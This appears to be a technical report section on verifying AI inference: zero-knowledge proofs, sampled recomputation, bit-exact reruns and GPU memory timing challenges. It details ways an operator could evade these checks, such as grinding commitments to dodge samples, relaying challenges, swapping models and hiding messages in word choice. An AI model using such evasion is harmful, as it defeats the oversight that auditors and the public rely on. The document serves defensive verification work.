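The auditor could wait until the provider has published the hash of model 51 before handing over the questions. The provider could no longer train model 51 on them without changing the hash, but it could train the next model on them, so the auditor would need new questions for each model. Secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs, could keep both the questions and the model secret, but it adds a lot of computation and network traffic.

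Many proof systems also depend on public parameters that someone creates from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs, much as a thief with a chip maker's certifying key can forge attestations. Developers can reduce this risk by having many people create the parameters together, so that the secret is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. Some proof systems don't need a secret number.

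### Proofs for larger models

Proof systems work with whole numbers from a fixed range, while language models use fractions and functions that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch and the size of the models as the main reasons why proofs are slow and can lose precision.

Generating proofs has become much faster since 2024. *zkGPT* (2025) proves a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, although GPT-2 has about 500 times as many weights as the small model from 2024. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. It saves work by proving that a finished answer is correct instead of proving each step of generating it. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The paper reports up to 1,855 tokens a minute when several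 machines share the work. Six of its ten authors work for Lagrange Labs, but a peer-reviewed security conference accepted it.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work for a model with 70 billion weights by proving only part of each run. The system divides the model's calculation into 163 chunks, commits to the values passed between them, and then proves the first and last chunks and three random ones in between. For one run of Llama-2-70B, this took 1,259 seconds (21 minutes) on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Checking took 46.3 seconds and didn't require the weights.

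If one of the 161 middle chunks is false, the chance that it is among the three is 3/161, or 1.9%. The auditor would need 37 independent checks of the same fault for an even chance of finding it, and 160 for a 95% chance. Proving more chunks raises the chance but takes longer. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them.

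The provider also must not be able to choose the sample. If the random choice depends only on the provider's commitments, the provider can keep changing them until the sample misses the false chunk. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. At that speed, evading a sample that catches 99.9% of cheating would take about 1,000 attempts, or 12.5 seconds. The auditor can prevent this by sending a random number after the provider has committed.

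The prototype doesn't yet hide the weights completely, because it leaves out the random numbers that make a proof zero-knowledge. It also uses test parameters that could let whoever generated them forge proofs.

The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and that version may behave differently from the original. In an early experiment, coarse rounding made TinyLlama produce nonsense, which a proof would have certified as correctly computed. After Lim and Yong changed the rounding, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of more than 334,000 test positions. A proven safety score would therefore apply to the whole-number version. As with a compressed copy, the provider could avoid the problem by serving that version.

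### Comparing the costs

Polyhedra, a company that develops proof software, reports a proving time of about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. The figure also appears in a preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues about Polyhedra's software. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of published speeds, found that the preprint describes no experimental set-up and has not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the company's claim.

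In August 2026, the start-up Attestable (unrelated to the Attestable Audits prototype) announced that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, and it has raised $20 million, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. It aims to let AI companies prove to governments and one another that they follow agreed security rules.

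Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 GPU, with checks that take less than a second. This would be a large improvement, but noze points out that Attestable hasn't named its proof system or published the total proving time, the memory required or a security analysis. As of 12 August, outsiders had no way to repeat the tests, and Attestable calls its figures "alpha results". Attestable rounds the numbers in the model's matrix multiplications to integers, so an auditor would have to check whether the rounding changes the model's behaviour.

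Suppose a safety audit produces 500 answers of 100 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens. The table shows how long that would take at each reported speed.

| Method | Machine and model | Speed | Time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, Polyhedra | One processor core, Llama-3 8B | 150 seconds per token | 87 days |
| Proof, Gailly and colleagues | One machine, Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | 9.7 hours |
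| Proof, Attestable's claim | One H100 GPU, Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 16 minutes |
| TEE, Attestable Audits | Four processor cores, Llama-3.1 8B at 4 bits | 1.84 tokens per second | 7.5 hours |
| No proof, Attestable Audits | One L40S GPU, Llama-3.1 8B at 16 bits | 202 tokens per second | 4 minutes |

The machines and models differ too much for a precise comparison. If Polyhedra's work divided perfectly among four cores, it would take about 22 days, still almost 70 times as long as in the TEE. The 87-day figure may be too high because it assumes that every token takes the same time to prove. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes combining several tokens in one proof, which reduces the proving time per token. Similarly, Lim and Yong found that doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens on TinyLlama raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds.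 Attestable's 53 tokens per second may include the prompt as well as the answer, so the 16-minute figure could be too low.

Proofs look feasible for a one-off audit of a small model, but the evidence that they are feasible for large models is still weak. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that governance researchers consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the most advanced models. They propose proving random samples of a training run instead of all of it.

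### Running the work again

Recomputation is simpler. The provider records each prompt, answer and model version, and commits to the record with a hash. A checker then reruns a random sample of the entries on a machine the provider doesn't control.

If the provider has falsified a fraction *f* of the entries, each random pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*. The chance of finding at least one in *k* picks is:

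P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of the hospital's answers, the checker has a 63% chance of finding at least one false entry after picking 100 at random.

| Share of false entries | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are the same for a record of 100,000 answers as for a billion, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Checking a large service therefore means repeating only a small fraction of its answers, but it would probably miss a handful of false ones. For a benchmark with only 500 questions, the checker might as well repeat them all. Recomputation also can't reveal work the provider never declared.

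Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates the computation needed to check a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Rerunning 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations and have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that falsified 0.1% of its records. Spread over a day, that is 44 trillion operations a second, while one large server processor has a theoretical peak of about 27 trillion. Cankaya expects tens to hundreds of processors to be enough in practice, even with slow software that imitates a GPU.

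Recomputation reveals the exact weights and the prompts to the checker, who needs both to repeat the computation. The provider could require the checker to work in a guarded room on a machine with no network connection, but the parties would then have to agree on who supplies and inspects the machine. If the model is openly available and the prompts are public, anyone can be the checker.

### Getting exactly the same numbers

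Chips differ in how they round numbers, so an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, and any tolerance for mismatches leaves room for cheating. Cankaya, who works for MIRI, warns that an operator could hide messages in the model's choice of words or run undeclared work alongside the declared work.

Many of these differences are predictable, however. Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on NVIDIA GPUs with two common software packages and got identical results, down to the last bit, when the conditions were the same. Two different cards of the same model also matched. To repeat a result, the checker needs to know:

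- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format that the provider used
- how the provider divided the work among GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- how many requests the GPU processed together at each step, known as the batch size.

The batch size matters because it changes the order in which the software adds numbers. Cankaya found that the contents of the other requests made no difference. Changing NVIDIA's software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

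Some programs do give unpredictable results because they let parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Cankaya found this only in certain software for models with compressed, whole-number weights. Switching to a different program fixed the problem for one of the affected models.

Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test with Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, the software exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in one part of the model. It matched results from four types of NVIDIA GPU. A checker can therefore verify work done on an NVIDIA GPU without owning one or relying on NVIDIA's signing keys. The checker must still trust its own processor, but it can choose any make and repeat the calculation on another.

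The provider can record a hash of the values in the model's last layer instead of storing all the intermediate values, and the checker can compare that hash with its own. Since the last layer's values depend on all the earlier calculations, a match is strong evidence that the provider ran the stated model with the stated software.

The imitation software doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, though Cankaya expects it to work for them. Most leading models are of this type. The software also doesn't cover training, where unpredictable addition is more common. Some of NVIDIA's programs for short texts on newer GPUs are secret and would need further analysis.

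A provider can also adapt its software so that results are always repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that controls the hardware and software closely enough to give bit-exact results. Its developers call the loss of performance negligible. Each answer comes with a receipt and a pointer to a stored record, so that others can repeat the request under the same conditions. Cankaya cites an earlier approach that made results independent of the batch size but reduced throughput by about 20%. The loss of performance seems to depend a lot on how well engineers adapt the software.

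### When the answers can't match

A checker can't require an exact match when an AI agent searches the live web or uses a commercial model whose random choices can't be reproduced. The checker then has to decide whether two different answers are similar enough.

Alimoğlu (2026) tested this in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* with an agent that answered questions using text from a public dataset. A program scored how different two answers were in meaning, and the checker accepted an answer if its score was below a fixed limit. The checker rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions and accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats. But when the dishonest party invented an answer to the *same* question, the checker accepted it in 27 of 29 trials.

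The checker had already run each question five times. More runs wouldn't have helped, because they would only have measured the difference between the answers more precisely, and for the invented answers that difference really was below the limit. A limit set for each case from how much its reruns varied caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed limit that also accepted every honest answer caught 9. This is a small test by one researcher, but it exposes an important assumption in the sampling formula.

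The formula holds only if the checker recognises every false entry it picks. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ᵏ. With 1% false entries and 299 picks, a checker that recognises every false entry has a 95% chance of detecting at least one. If it recognises only 2 in 29, as with the fixed limit, the chance falls to about 19%. A provider that knows which false answers will pass could avoid detection entirely.

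### Timing a machine's memory

The memory challenges proposed for inspecting data centres could also help an auditor. The auditor sends a nonce that sets the order in which the machine reads the weights from its memory, so the operator can't prepare the reply in advance. The machine combines the weights into a short hash and has to reply before a deadline, which it should miss if it has to fetch the weights from somewhere else.

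Software-based attestation uses the same idea to check a program. An altered program could imitate the original by reading from a clean copy, but the extra steps would slow it down. Ménétrey and colleagues note that software-based attestation doesn't depend on particular hardware and suits low-cost devices. It needs no secret key in the chip that an attacker could steal.

The checker has to know how fast the machine is. Suppose a model takes up 60 GB and the GPU can read its own memory at 3,000 GB per second, so an honest reply takes 20 milliseconds. If the operator has moved the whole model to the server's main memory, which can send the GPU only 50 GB per second, the reply takes at least 1.2 seconds, and the checker can easily notice the delay.

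Smaller changes are harder to detect, because the GPU can fetch missing data while it reads the rest.

| Deadline | Data that can arrive from main memory at 50 GB per second | Data that can arrive from a neighbouring GPU at 500 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 1 GB | 10 GB |
| 30 milliseconds | 1.5 GB | 15 GB |
| 40 milliseconds | 2 GB | 20 GB |

A remote checker has to allow for network delays, which gives the operator more time. The operator could also use a faster chip than it has declared, or pass the challenge to another machine that holds the real model. The checker would therefore need to be close to the machine, control its connections and measure its speed independently. Relying on the chip maker's published speed would bring back some of the trust the method is supposed to avoid. GPU speed also varies with temperature and workload, which makes a tight deadline hard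 to set.

The checker also needs the correct reply. It could calculate the reply from its own copy of the weights, or someone with access to the weights could prepare a secret list of challenges and replies, each pair to be used only once. With the list, the checker never sees the weights, and each reply reveals only a short hash.

Even a correct reply that arrives on time doesn't show what the machine is computing. If the GPU's memory has room for a second model, the checker could fill the spare memory with random data and include that data in the challenge. But the model normally needs some of that memory to work, so filling it would interrupt the service. The operator could also load a different model as soon as the challenge ends. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times would make this harder, and one 20-millisecond challenge a minute would take up only about 0.03% of the GPU's time.
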